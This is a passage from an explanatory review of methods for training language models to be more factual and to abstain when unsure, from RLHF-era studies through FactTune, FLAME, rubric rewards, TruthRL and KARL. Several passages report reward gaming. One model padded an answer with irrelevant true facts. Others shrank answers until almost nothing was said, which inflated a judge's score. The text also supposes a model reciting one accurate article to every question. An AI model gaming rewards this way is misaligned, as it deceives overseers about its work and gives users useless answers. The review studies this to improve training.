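Human judges found much less improvement. In their results section, Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement in human ratings "small but significant", although in the introduction they say InstructGPT gives true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. In the acknowledgements, they thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated the gains of the models trained with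 reinforcement learning.

The scorer was trained on answers from earlier models, and reinforcement learning produces different kinds of answers. Nakano and colleagues used human judges for WebGPT for this reason. The scorer was known to score carefully qualified answers too low, so it should have underrated tuned models, but it overrated InstructGPT. An automated judge validated on one family of models can therefore be wrong about another in ways that are hard to predict, and a table like the one above can't establish how much preference training improved truthfulness.

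Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges on simple questions partly because they asked its raters to reward humility about what one can know. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, the model began by saying that nobody can accurately predict the outcome. It also accepted false premises. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories and credited one to "some experts". Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of questions with false premises in the training data.

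*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's models were trained on two kinds of comparison. In one set of conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and picked the "more helpful and honest" reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which training then discouraged. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what these words meant.

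Bai and colleagues did not make honesty an explicit aim, because they thought methods other than pure human feedback might be more efficient at it, and they noted that many sources of truth do not depend on human judgment. After RLHF, the large models still scored higher on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, and the gain grew with model size, though multiple-choice scores are weaker evidence than written answers. The larger models did not improve on TriviaQA, a standard test that mainly requires knowing facts. This would be expected if preference training changes which answers a model gives more than it changes what the model knows.

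According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose after RLHF, but calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse. The two results are compatible because accuracy depends on which answer the model ranks highest, while calibration depends on how much probability it gives that answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question and gives its preferred answer a probability of 60%. If the reward model tends to favour the same answer, training could multiply the odds of that answer by six, raising its probability to 90%. The model would still be right 60% of the time but would now be badly overconfident. This mechanism is possible but has not been established for GPT-4.

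### Agreement between raters

References should make raters more consistent as well as more accurate. Nakano and colleagues argue that a clear procedure for checking support leaves less room for disagreement than asking whether an arbitrary claim is true. Their raters agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, about the same rate as InstructGPT's raters, who had no such references for most tasks. The tasks were too different for a fair test, and both figures measure agreement on which answer was better overall, including its style and usefulness. Still, the figures provide no evidence that references removed most of the disagreement.

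Agreement among raters does not guarantee truth, because they may share a misconception or miss the same error. Nakano and colleagues found that their raters struggled to spot subtle hallucinations, so they did not directly measure how often WebGPT hallucinated on ELI5. They inferred that it hallucinated less than GPT-3, based on earlier research on retrieval and the fact that it matched the contractors on factual accuracy.

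### What remains of the practice

Several parts of these methods are still in use. Developers still fit reward models to comparisons between answers, and Shapira and colleagues used best-of-$n$ selection in their 2026 tests of sycophancy. AI assistants now commonly search the web and link to sources.

Automatic checks have replaced human judgments mainly on tasks with known answers, such as the mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek-R1. Recent work on small search agents also rewards final answers that a program can verify, whereas WebGPT needed people to compare pairs of answers. Most claims in a paragraph-length explanation have no known answer to check against. Checking them by hand took Nakano and colleagues ten minutes per comparison, and their raters still missed errors, so there is good reason to try automating the work.

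## Experiments with automated fact-checking as feedback

Sewon Min and colleagues, who created the FActScore measure of factual precision, paid professional fact-checkers about $2,000 to check 505 biographies written by language models, at about nine minutes each. That is affordable for a test, but training needs many more labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) trained models on 2,880 biographies, which would have taken 432 hours to check at nine minutes each. Reinforcement learning needs new labels at every step because the model keeps writing new answers. With a typical batch of 8 answers to each of 64 prompts, one step would take a human checker about 77 hours.

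Programs can fact-check an answer in seconds. One language model splits the answer into claims, and another compares each claim with a reference text or search results. The share of claims that pass becomes the answer's label. Tian and colleagues used such labels in place of human preferences. Later groups combined them with ratings of helpfulness, because a model trained only for truthfulness can learn to write very little.

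### FactTune

The method of Tian and colleagues, known as FactTune, has five steps:

1. A model writes several answers to each prompt. Llama-1 7B, an early open model from Meta, wrote ten biographies of each of 288 well-known people. For a second dataset, it wrote six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions.
2. GPT-3.5 splits every answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello".
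3. A program scores each claim and averages the scores over the answer.
4. For every two answers to the same prompt, the program labels the one with the higher average as preferred and drops ties. Ten biographies give 45 pairs, so 288 people give up to 12,960.
5. The researchers fine-tune a model on all the answers and then apply DPO, which trains directly on the preference pairs.

They tried two kinds of score for the third step. One is FActScore itself, in which a small Llama model trained for fact-checking decides whether the Wikipedia article supports the claim. The other needs no reference text and relies on the model's consistency. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama-1 answers it 20 times, and a program groups the answers that match. If $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$, the claim's score is either the largest share or the expected confidence,

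$$\text{EC} = \sum_j p_j^2.$$

Suppose 14 of the 20 answers give 1955 as Yo-Yo Ma's birth year and 6 give 1953. The largest share is 0.7, and the expected confidence is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. If the model is well calibrated, 0.58 is also the chance that a randomly drawn answer is right.

Both consistency scores depend on the question, not on the biography's answer to it. A biography that gives 1953 gets the same score for this claim as one that gives 1955. Training on these scores can therefore teach a model which kinds of fact to mention, but not directly which version is true. Like the entropy labels in R-Tuning, the scores fail on imitative falsehoods. They also depend on how the question is worded. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could split the answers between the cello and basketball, and make the model look unsure of something it knows.

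The table gives results for Llama-2 7B on 125 people and 100 medical conditions that were not in the training data. The counts are claims per answer.

| Model | Biographies: true / false | Error rate | Medical: true / false | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 31.3% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 37.3% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 / 6.3 | 22.6% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 38.1% |
| FactTune, Wikipedia score | 19.3 / 2.8 | 12.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 19.1% |
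| FactTune, largest share | 11.7 / 3.5 | 21.7% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 29.4% |
| FactTune, expected confidence | 12.7 / 3.7 | 20.3% | 12.8 / 5.2 | 29.0% |

Compared with SFT, training with the Wikipedia score lowered the error rate by 62% on biographies and 49% on medical questions. Training with the consistency scores lowered it by 31 to 35% on biographies and 21 to 22% on medical questions. Compared with Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback, training with the Wikipedia score lowered the error rate by 47% on biographies and 50% on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives the reduction for biographies as 53%, but that is the share of the error rate that remained. The often-quoted figures of 58% and 40% come from the 2023 preprint, which had smaller test sets.

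Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant, whereas the FactTune models were trained on the same task they were tested on. When Tian and colleagues applied the method to Llama-2-Chat, training with the Wikipedia score lowered its error rate by only 21% on biographies and 13% on medical questions. When they trained on one subject and tested on the other, the error rate fell by 10% and 4%. Much of the benefit was therefore specific to the kind of answer used in training.

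The Wikipedia-scored model wrote more true claims than the SFT model on both tasks, so it did not gain precision by writing less. However, GPT-4 judged it more fluent than the SFT model on only 33 of 100 samples, compared with 75 and 80 for the two consistency-scored models. A sample biography of Greta Gerwig from the Llama-1 version names the same two films twice in five sentences. It also credits her with a Best Actress nomination for *Lady Bird*, a film she directed but did not act in.

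FActScore supplied both the training labels and the test results in this experiment, so the improvement could partly reflect the checker's quirks. To find out, the researchers hired people to check 25 answers from each of two Llama-1 models, before and after training with the Wikipedia score:

| Task | Judge | SFT | FactTune | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | people | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 points |
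| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 points |
| Medical | people | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 points |
| Medical | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 points |

The gains are real by this standard, though FActScore overstated the medical gain by about ten points. The human judges used the same Wikipedia articles as the program, so their verdicts test how well the program checks claims against an article, but not whether the article is correct or complete.

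### FLAME: facts among ordinary requests

People ask an assistant for much more than biographies. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied how to improve truthfulness during general training without losing the ability to follow instructions. (This is Sheng-Chieh Lin, not the Stephanie Lin of TruthfulQA.) Their initial pilot study, on biographies, is one of the clearest tests of the imitation argument.

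In the pilot, Llama-2 7B wrote biographies both from memory and with Wikipedia passages in its input. The passages helped a great deal, raising FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. The researchers then trained models on both sets of biographies and tested them without passages:

| Training | FActScore | True / false claims |
|---|---|---|
| none | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
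| SFT on biographies written with passages | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, with-passage biographies preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

Models trained on the more accurate texts were less accurate than those trained on the less accurate texts, by about two points with SFT and 18 with DPO. In the last row, the preferred text in every pair was generally truer, but the trained model still made 34.9 false claims per biography. A likely reason is that the preferred texts contained details the model could not have recalled without the passages.

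The main experiment used Llama-2 70B. Lin, Gao and colleagues followed the ordinary procedure by training it with SFT on 3,200 prompts with human answers, then with DPO on pairs of responses that the SFT model had scored for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Both stages made biographies less accurate. The pretrained model, with five examples in its prompt, made 15.3 true and 13.5 false claims per biography. SFT raised these numbers to 21.1 and 26.8, and DPO raised them to 24.6 and 35.0. At each stage, about seven in ten of the additional claims were false.

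Ordinary preference training did less consistent harm on a set of other factual requests, where DPO raised FActScore by three points but also increased the number of false claims. The helpfulness score favoured long, detailed answers, so the model made more claims, with varying accuracy. These preferences came from a model, but Llama-2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained on its own data, did even worse on biographies, with 43.6 false claims and a FActScore of 33.2.

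FLAME changes both stages, but only for prompts that call for facts. The SFT model identifies these by judging whether a reply needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia, as a brief history of coffee would but a story about a pig who goes to the moon would not. Of the 3,200 prompts, 1,013 counted as factual. For each of these, the researchers showed the pretrained model five similar prompts with human answers, then used ten answers it generated in place of the human one. They kept the human answers for the rest.

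For the DPO stage, the model writes four answers to each new prompt and ranks them for helpfulness as before. On factual prompts, a separate checker also splits the answers into claims, looks up Wikipedia passages and computes each answer's share of true claims. The answers with the highest and lowest shares form an additional pair. The researchers discard this pair if its answers differ by more than half a point in helpfulness, so that the factual preference does not conflict with the helpfulness preference. The final training set has 18,603 helpfulness pairs and 4,211 factual pairs, and training draws equally from both.

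The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's responses to those of the ordinary SFT-and-DPO model on 805 varied requests, so the ordinary model scores 50% by definition.

| Training of Llama-2 70B | Win rate | FActScore, biographies | True / false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary SFT | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| ordinary SFT and DPO | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 |
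| ordinary SFT, DPO on factual pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| FLAME's SFT only | 29.1% | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 |
| FLAME's SFT, ordinary DPO | 50.4% | 46.3 | 24.0 / 28.7 |
| FLAME, both stages | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 |

A model trained with FLAME made 6.5 fewer false claims and 1.3 more true ones per biography than a model trained with the ordinary procedure, and it was no worse at following instructions. Most of the gain on biographies came from the changed SFT data. On the two other sets of factual requests, the factual pairs contributed more than the SFT data.

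Sorting the prompts mattered mainly for helpfulness. When the researchers added FLAME's factual pairs to the ordinary SFT model without sorting, FActScore was slightly higher (46.8 instead of 45.0), but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. The pretrained model prompted with five examples still had the highest FActScore, 53.1, so FLAME recovered only part of the factual accuracy lost in general training.

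### Precision against detail

FactTune and FLAME both rank answers by factual precision, which doesn't measure how much an answer tells the reader. Suppose answer A makes 10 claims, of which 8 are true, and answer B makes 20, of which 15 are true. A ranks higher whatever the reader's purpose, because its precision is 0.80 and B's is 0.75. But B contains seven more true claims, along with three more false ones. Someone who wants an overview and will check the details may prefer B, while a patient reading about drug doses may well prefer A.

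The same arithmetic shows how training for precision can shrink an answer. Take an answer with $F$ true claims out of $T$, and let the model consider another claim that is true with probability $p$. Adding it raises the expected precision only if

$$\frac{F+p}{T+1} > \frac{F}{T}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{F}{T}.$$

A new claim therefore raises expected precision only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. For A, its probability must be above 80%. Dropping a claim that is less certain than average also raises expected precision, and each cut raises the average. An optimizer that keeps making these cuts will leave only the claim with the highest estimated probability. The threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues avoids this problem because it scores every claim against a fixed threshold.

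FactTune did not collapse in this way, perhaps because DPO used only complete answers that an ordinary model had written. Reinforcement learning lets the model keep searching for shorter ones. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, found that rewarding precision alone made answers much shorter and less detailed.

A reward for detail as well as precision could also be gamed. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one of Chen and colleagues' early models replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details about his work were hard to find, and that it could explain immigration law instead. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but almost useless. Chen and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a model could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

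### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues wanted to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had hallucination rates 10 and 13 points higher on average than comparable models without this training. The researchers suspected that the usual training on mathematics and code had neglected facts. Their reward for an answer to a factual question has three terms:

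$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,W.$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the number of claims to avoid division by zero. The second grows with the number of true claims, but more and more slowly. In the third, $W$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better overall than one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

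With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first two terms give these scores for the two answers above:

| Answer | Precision term | Detail term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 8 true of 10 | 0.727 | 0.220 | 0.947 |
| B: 15 true of 20 | 0.714 | 0.277 | 0.992 |

B now scores higher, unless the judge finds that only A improves on the starting model's answer. With $\mu = 0.1$, that finding would raise A's score to 1.047. The detail term also makes it worthwhile to include less certain claims. Adding a claim to B raises the precision term only if the claim is at least 71% likely to be true, but raises the sum if it is at least 63% likely. By choosing the constants, the developer therefore sets how many errors to accept in return for more information.

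The other obstacle was speed, because the checker, VeriScore, took about two minutes per answer. It breaks answers into claims as FActScore does but looks for evidence with Google Search. The researchers cut the time to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. They then trained a model in two stages. The first was SFT on 3,000 invented prompts, using the most precise of ten answers to each as the target, and the second was reinforcement learning on 4,000 more prompts.

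Averaged over the six question sets, precision rose by 23.1 percentage points and the number of true claims rose by 23%, so the gain in precision did not come from giving shorter answers. An automated judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's at least half the time.

Other groups changed the material the checker works on. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training begins, which avoids searching during training. It also adds a score for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. The length penalty discourages padding but also favours brief answers, so the other parts of the reward have to preserve the detail.

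*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies the idea to the chain of thought. A language model checks whether the evidence supports each of the $N$ sentences $z_j$ in the reasoning, and the reward adds the average to the score for a correct final answer:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j).$$

This gives the model some feedback even when every attempt at a hard question ends in the wrong answer. But the average has the same weakness as factual precision, because leaving out a doubtful sentence can raise it. The reward for the final answer counteracts this only if the model needs that sentence to reach the right answer.

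### Checklists for each question

Counting true claims gives a person's profession the same weight as the name of their primary school. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count with a rubric, a list of the points that a good answer to a particular question should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a rubric for every question, and a third model merged the two into a list of at most 25 points, some required and some optional. An answer earns 0.8 for covering all the required points and partial credit for covering only some. Optional points can add at most 0.2 more, and only if the answer covers every required point.

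The researchers trained two small open models on 4,000 prompts, half of them with a document to answer from, and varied only the reward. Their truth score $G$ is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. With $C$ for rubric coverage and $W$ for a win against the starting model's answer, the main results on four sets of factual tasks were:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: error-free | Coverage | Claims | DeepSeek 8B: error-free | Coverage | Claims |
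|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| $G$ | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1W$ | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 |
| $0.5G + 0.5C$ | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 49.9% | 45.7% | 17.3 |
| $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W$ | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |
| $C$ | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |

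Training for truth alone more than halved the number of claims in the DeepSeek model's answers. In early runs, its answers shrank so fast that the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones. Training for coverage alone produced long answers that were seldom free of errors. The combined reward in the fifth row improved both measures in both models. Wang and colleagues prefer it because it also improved results on tasks unlike those in training, including creative writing, where the reward for truth alone made results worse.

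The comparison with Meta's earlier reward is not quite fair. Wang and colleagues kept its terms for detail and relevance but replaced precision with the all-or-nothing score $G$, which penalizes long answers much more. If each claim is 95% likely to be true, an answer with 10 claims has no errors 60% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36%. The third row therefore does not show how Chen and colleagues' own reward would have performed.

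The all-or-nothing measure also exaggerates the damage from training for coverage. On the questions that came with a document, Gemini rated 45.7% of the original Qwen model's answers error-free, with an average of 9.7 claims per answer. After training for coverage alone, the figures were 27.1% and 28.5 claims. If errors were independent and every answer had the average number of claims, accuracy per claim would have risen from about 92% to 96%. By the same rough calculation, about 97% of claims were correct for both the model trained for truth alone and the model trained with the combined reward, but the truth-only model made just 4.6 claims per answer, compared with 15.5 for the combined-reward model. This is good evidence that the rubric kept useful detail when the model had a document to work from.

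The results were much worse for biographies written from memory, the task on which FactTune and FLAME had made their gains. The original Qwen model wrote an error-free biography about 10% of the time, but after training with any of the rewards it did so less than 1% of the time. Coverage also fell sharply. The paper attributes low scores on this task to gaps in the models' knowledge, but those gaps would not explain why scores fell after training. Because the drop is so similar under every reward, a difference in test conditions may be responsible.

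### When the checker is wrong

In the worked example, if the checker misses the evidence for one of A's true claims, A's precision falls from 0.80 to 0.70, and B wins instead. Lin, Gao and colleagues tested their checker by ranking answers by the number of errors it found and comparing this with a ranking by the number of errors people found. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.34, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no association. Ignoring ties, this means that the checker and the human judges order a random pair of answers the same way 67% of the time. Training used only the highest- and lowest-scoring of four answers to each prompt, which are presumably easier to tell apart, so the training labels may have been more accurate than this.

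Splitting answers into single claims helped, as the correlation fell to 0.25 when the checker judged whole sentences. The researchers also had a model filter out sentences with no fact to check, such as an opening "Of course". The filter also removed real claims, such as the statement that the Commodore 128 succeeded the Commodore 64, and the model trained with it had a lower FActScore.

Random errors by the checker add noise to the training signal, but consistent errors can bias what the model learns. If an article omits many true details about obscure people, the checker will mark those details as false, and training will discourage the model from stating them. If the checker accepts any false claim that resembles the source, the model can learn to write more such claims. Rubrics carry a similar risk. Half of the prompts in Wang and colleagues' training set came without a document, so if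 the models that wrote the rubric made a mistake, the trained model is rewarded for repeating it.

An error does little harm, however, if it affects all answers alike. In the FactTune preprint, Tian and colleagues used either GPT-3.5 or a crude word-matching program to decide which sampled answers meant the same thing, and the program gave better results. They suspect that the program's errors all ran in the same direction, whereas GPT-3.5 erred in both directions and so disturbed the ranking more.

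Judges can also disagree about the answers that matter most. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the DeepSeek model trained with the reward in the third row of their table seemed to do best at writing biographies from memory. One judge, GPT-OSS, found 41.4% of the biographies free of errors, while the other, Gemini, found 15.6%. The model had learned to write almost nothing. GPT-OSS counted an average of 2.6 claims in each biography and found that they covered 0.5% of the points on the rubric.

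### Testing with the tool used for training

A model trained against a checker will tend to do well when a similar checker tests it, whether or not its answers are truer. The studies guard against this to different degrees. Tian and colleagues used FActScore for both training and testing but had people check a small sample. Lin, Gao and colleagues built their own checker for training and tested with FActScore, though both checkers consult Wikipedia and use a small Llama model to judge claims. They warn that nobody has carefully validated FActScore outside biographies, and that they do not know how far their models exploit its flaws. On the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which involves no claim checker, FLAME and the ordinary procedure both scored 30.5%. This tie does not support the gains on long answers, but it does not refute them either, because the test uses short answers and has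 its own faults.

Chen and colleagues trained with their fast version of VeriScore and tested with the original, and they offer this as partial evidence against overfitting. The switch rules out that the results depend on details of the fast version, but both versions follow the same procedure and would have the same blind spots. They also tested helpfulness by comparing the trained model's answers with the starting model's, which closely resembles the third term of the reward.

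Wang and colleagues gave the judge the same instructions in training and testing, and used the same models to write the rubrics for both. They averaged the verdicts of two judges and added tests from other sources, but one of those tests also grades answers against a checklist, which their reward had trained the models to satisfy. They report no human check of the trained models' answers.

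## Experiments that reward admitting uncertainty

When asked a short factual question, a model can only answer or abstain, whereas in a long answer it can leave out the claims it is unsure of. Right-or-wrong grading rewards abstaining no more than answering incorrectly. Since 2025, several groups have changed that reward and measured how models respond. They mostly use short questions, because a program or another language model can compare each reply with a reference answer.

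### The hallucination tax

Training a model to reason can make it less likely to abstain. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, but the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

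To test the models on problems without a solution, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini alter solvable ones. In one problem, consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one of them, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number, which is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", many answers fit. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of o3-mini's alterations and judged 87% of them sound.

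Abstention fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and on 8% afterwards, and the other three models ended at 1% or less. Shi and colleagues call this loss the hallucination tax. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only an abstention earned the point. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

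| Model | Word problems: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Factual questions: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

On solvable problems, accuracy mostly fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, and by up to 10 on a set of just 40 problems. It fell further when more of the training problems were unanswerable. When half were, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

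Shi and colleagues' experiment does not establish their conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Any careful reader could find the defect in their unanswerable problems, but a question about an obscure person's birthday has no such defect, even when the model lacks the date. The factual test also contained only questions without an answer, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that abstained on every one would have scored 100%.

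### Three rewards instead of two

Answerable questions can also teach a model to abstain if an abstention earns more than an error. The effect is easiest to see in a single training step of GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and two answers are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. With right-or-wrong rewards of 1 and 0, the group's mean is 0.25. With +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, the mean is −0.25. Relative to the mean, the answers then score:

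| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| the same, divided by the standard deviation | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| +1 / −1 / 0 | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| the same, divided by the standard deviation | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |

Under the first reward, the update makes abstentions less probable, exactly as it does errors. Under the second, it makes them more probable, though less strongly than right answers. With $c$ right and $w$ wrong answers in a group of $G$, an abstention scores $(w-c)/G$ relative to the mean, so training encourages it whenever errors outnumber right answers. This is the confidence-threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues with the threshold at 50%. More generally, if an abstention earns $a$ instead of 0, answering pays when

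$$p - (1-p) > a, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1+a}{2},$$

where $p$ is the chance of being right.

Zhepei Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the +1/0/−1 reward in *TruthRL*. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require combining several facts. In one version of the experiment, the models answered from memory. In the other, they were also given retrieved documents, which might not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B graded their answers against reference answers.

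They compared their method with several others, including SFT on the true answers and a version of R-Tuning. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and substituted "I don't know" for the true answer if all 256 were wrong. The most direct comparison is with the same reinforcement learning under right-or-wrong rewards, for which they used +1 and −1. (After division by the standard deviation, this gives the same values as 1 and 0.) These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the four test sets:

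| Training | With documents: right | Wrong | Abstained | From memory: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on true answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| +1/0/−1 reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

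When given documents, the TruthRL model made 35 fewer errors per hundred questions than the untrained model and gave about 7 more right answers. When answering from memory, it made 33 fewer errors and gave 1 fewer right answer. The paper's conclusion reports a 40-point reduction in errors, but that is relative to SFT, which had increased errors.

The right answers lost with TruthRL are more fairly measured against a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards, which shows how many questions the model could learn to answer. With documents, TruthRL gave 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones than that model. When both answered from memory, it gave 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones. Most users would accept either trade, but a benchmark that counts only right answers would rank TruthRL lower in both cases.

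The main score in the paper is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Wei and colleagues call it truthfulness, although a model that always abstained would never say anything false and would score 0. It is also the average training reward, so it favours the method trained on that reward. They tried abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 on CRAG with documents and found that 0 scored best:

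| Abstention reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the last model would score higher, at 51.6 against 49.2. A neutral reward is best for users who value an abstention at zero, and there is no reason to expect both a doctor and a quiz player to value it that way.

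The choice of grader also mattered. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a simple rule for comparing answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got none right. The rule probably marked correct answers as wrong when they were worded differently, so attempts were rarely rewarded. The results were more robust to the choice of judge model, with two others giving error rates for the trained model within about a percentage point of the original judge's.

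TruthRL reduced errors in models of all sizes, but by less in larger models, which made fewer errors to begin with. On CRAG with documents, the error rate fell from 45.1% to 21.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 27.1% to 18.2% for one with 32 billion.

### When a fixed reward makes a model stop answering

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining in two smaller models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. Right answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1. The second column, calculated from the formula above, gives the chance of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

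| Abstention reward | Break-even chance | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6% | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41% |

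A guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a reward of −0.5 a model has nothing to gain by abstaining, and neither model abstained. A model that could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would switch from always answering to always abstaining as soon as the chance of being right needed to break even exceeded its overall accuracy. Granite, which was right a little under half the time, came close to this. Qwen changed gradually and was right on 82% of the questions it still attempted at the highest reward, so it could evidently distinguish doubtful answers to some extent. With only about 100 test questions, though, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points. At a reward of 0, Qwen made as many errors as before training and gave ten fewer right answers.

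A reward can only encourage abstentions that the model produces during training. Granite almost never said "I don't know" to open-ended mathematics problems before this training, and after training with a reward of −0.25 it never did. Jha and colleagues then tried using SFT first, with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of the training questions. With this added step, the model abstained on 39% of the problems, but the share of right answers was only 35%.

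The opposite failure is a model that abstains on every question. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, sometimes saw this happen to Llama 3.1 8B within the first steps when they repeated the +1/0/−1 training on Natural Questions. They traced it to the makeup of the groups early in training. Most of the groups from which the model could learn about abstaining contained only errors and abstentions. In such groups, rewarding abstentions more than errors, by any amount, makes abstentions more probable. Once the model abstains in every sample, all rewards in a group are equal, and the model stops learning. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

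### Rewards that adapt to the question

KARL, a method from Gao and colleagues, sets the abstention reward separately for each group of sampled answers. If at least one answer in the group is right, KARL treats the question as within the model's knowledge, and an abstention earns −1, the same as an error. If none is right, an abstention earns +1. In the eight-answer example, which has two right answers, the abstentions would earn −1. To keep the model from learning to abstain too often, the first stage of training uses ordinary right-or-wrong rewards for half of the questions. If it used them for all questions, the model would stop abstaining, and the second stage could not bring abstention back.

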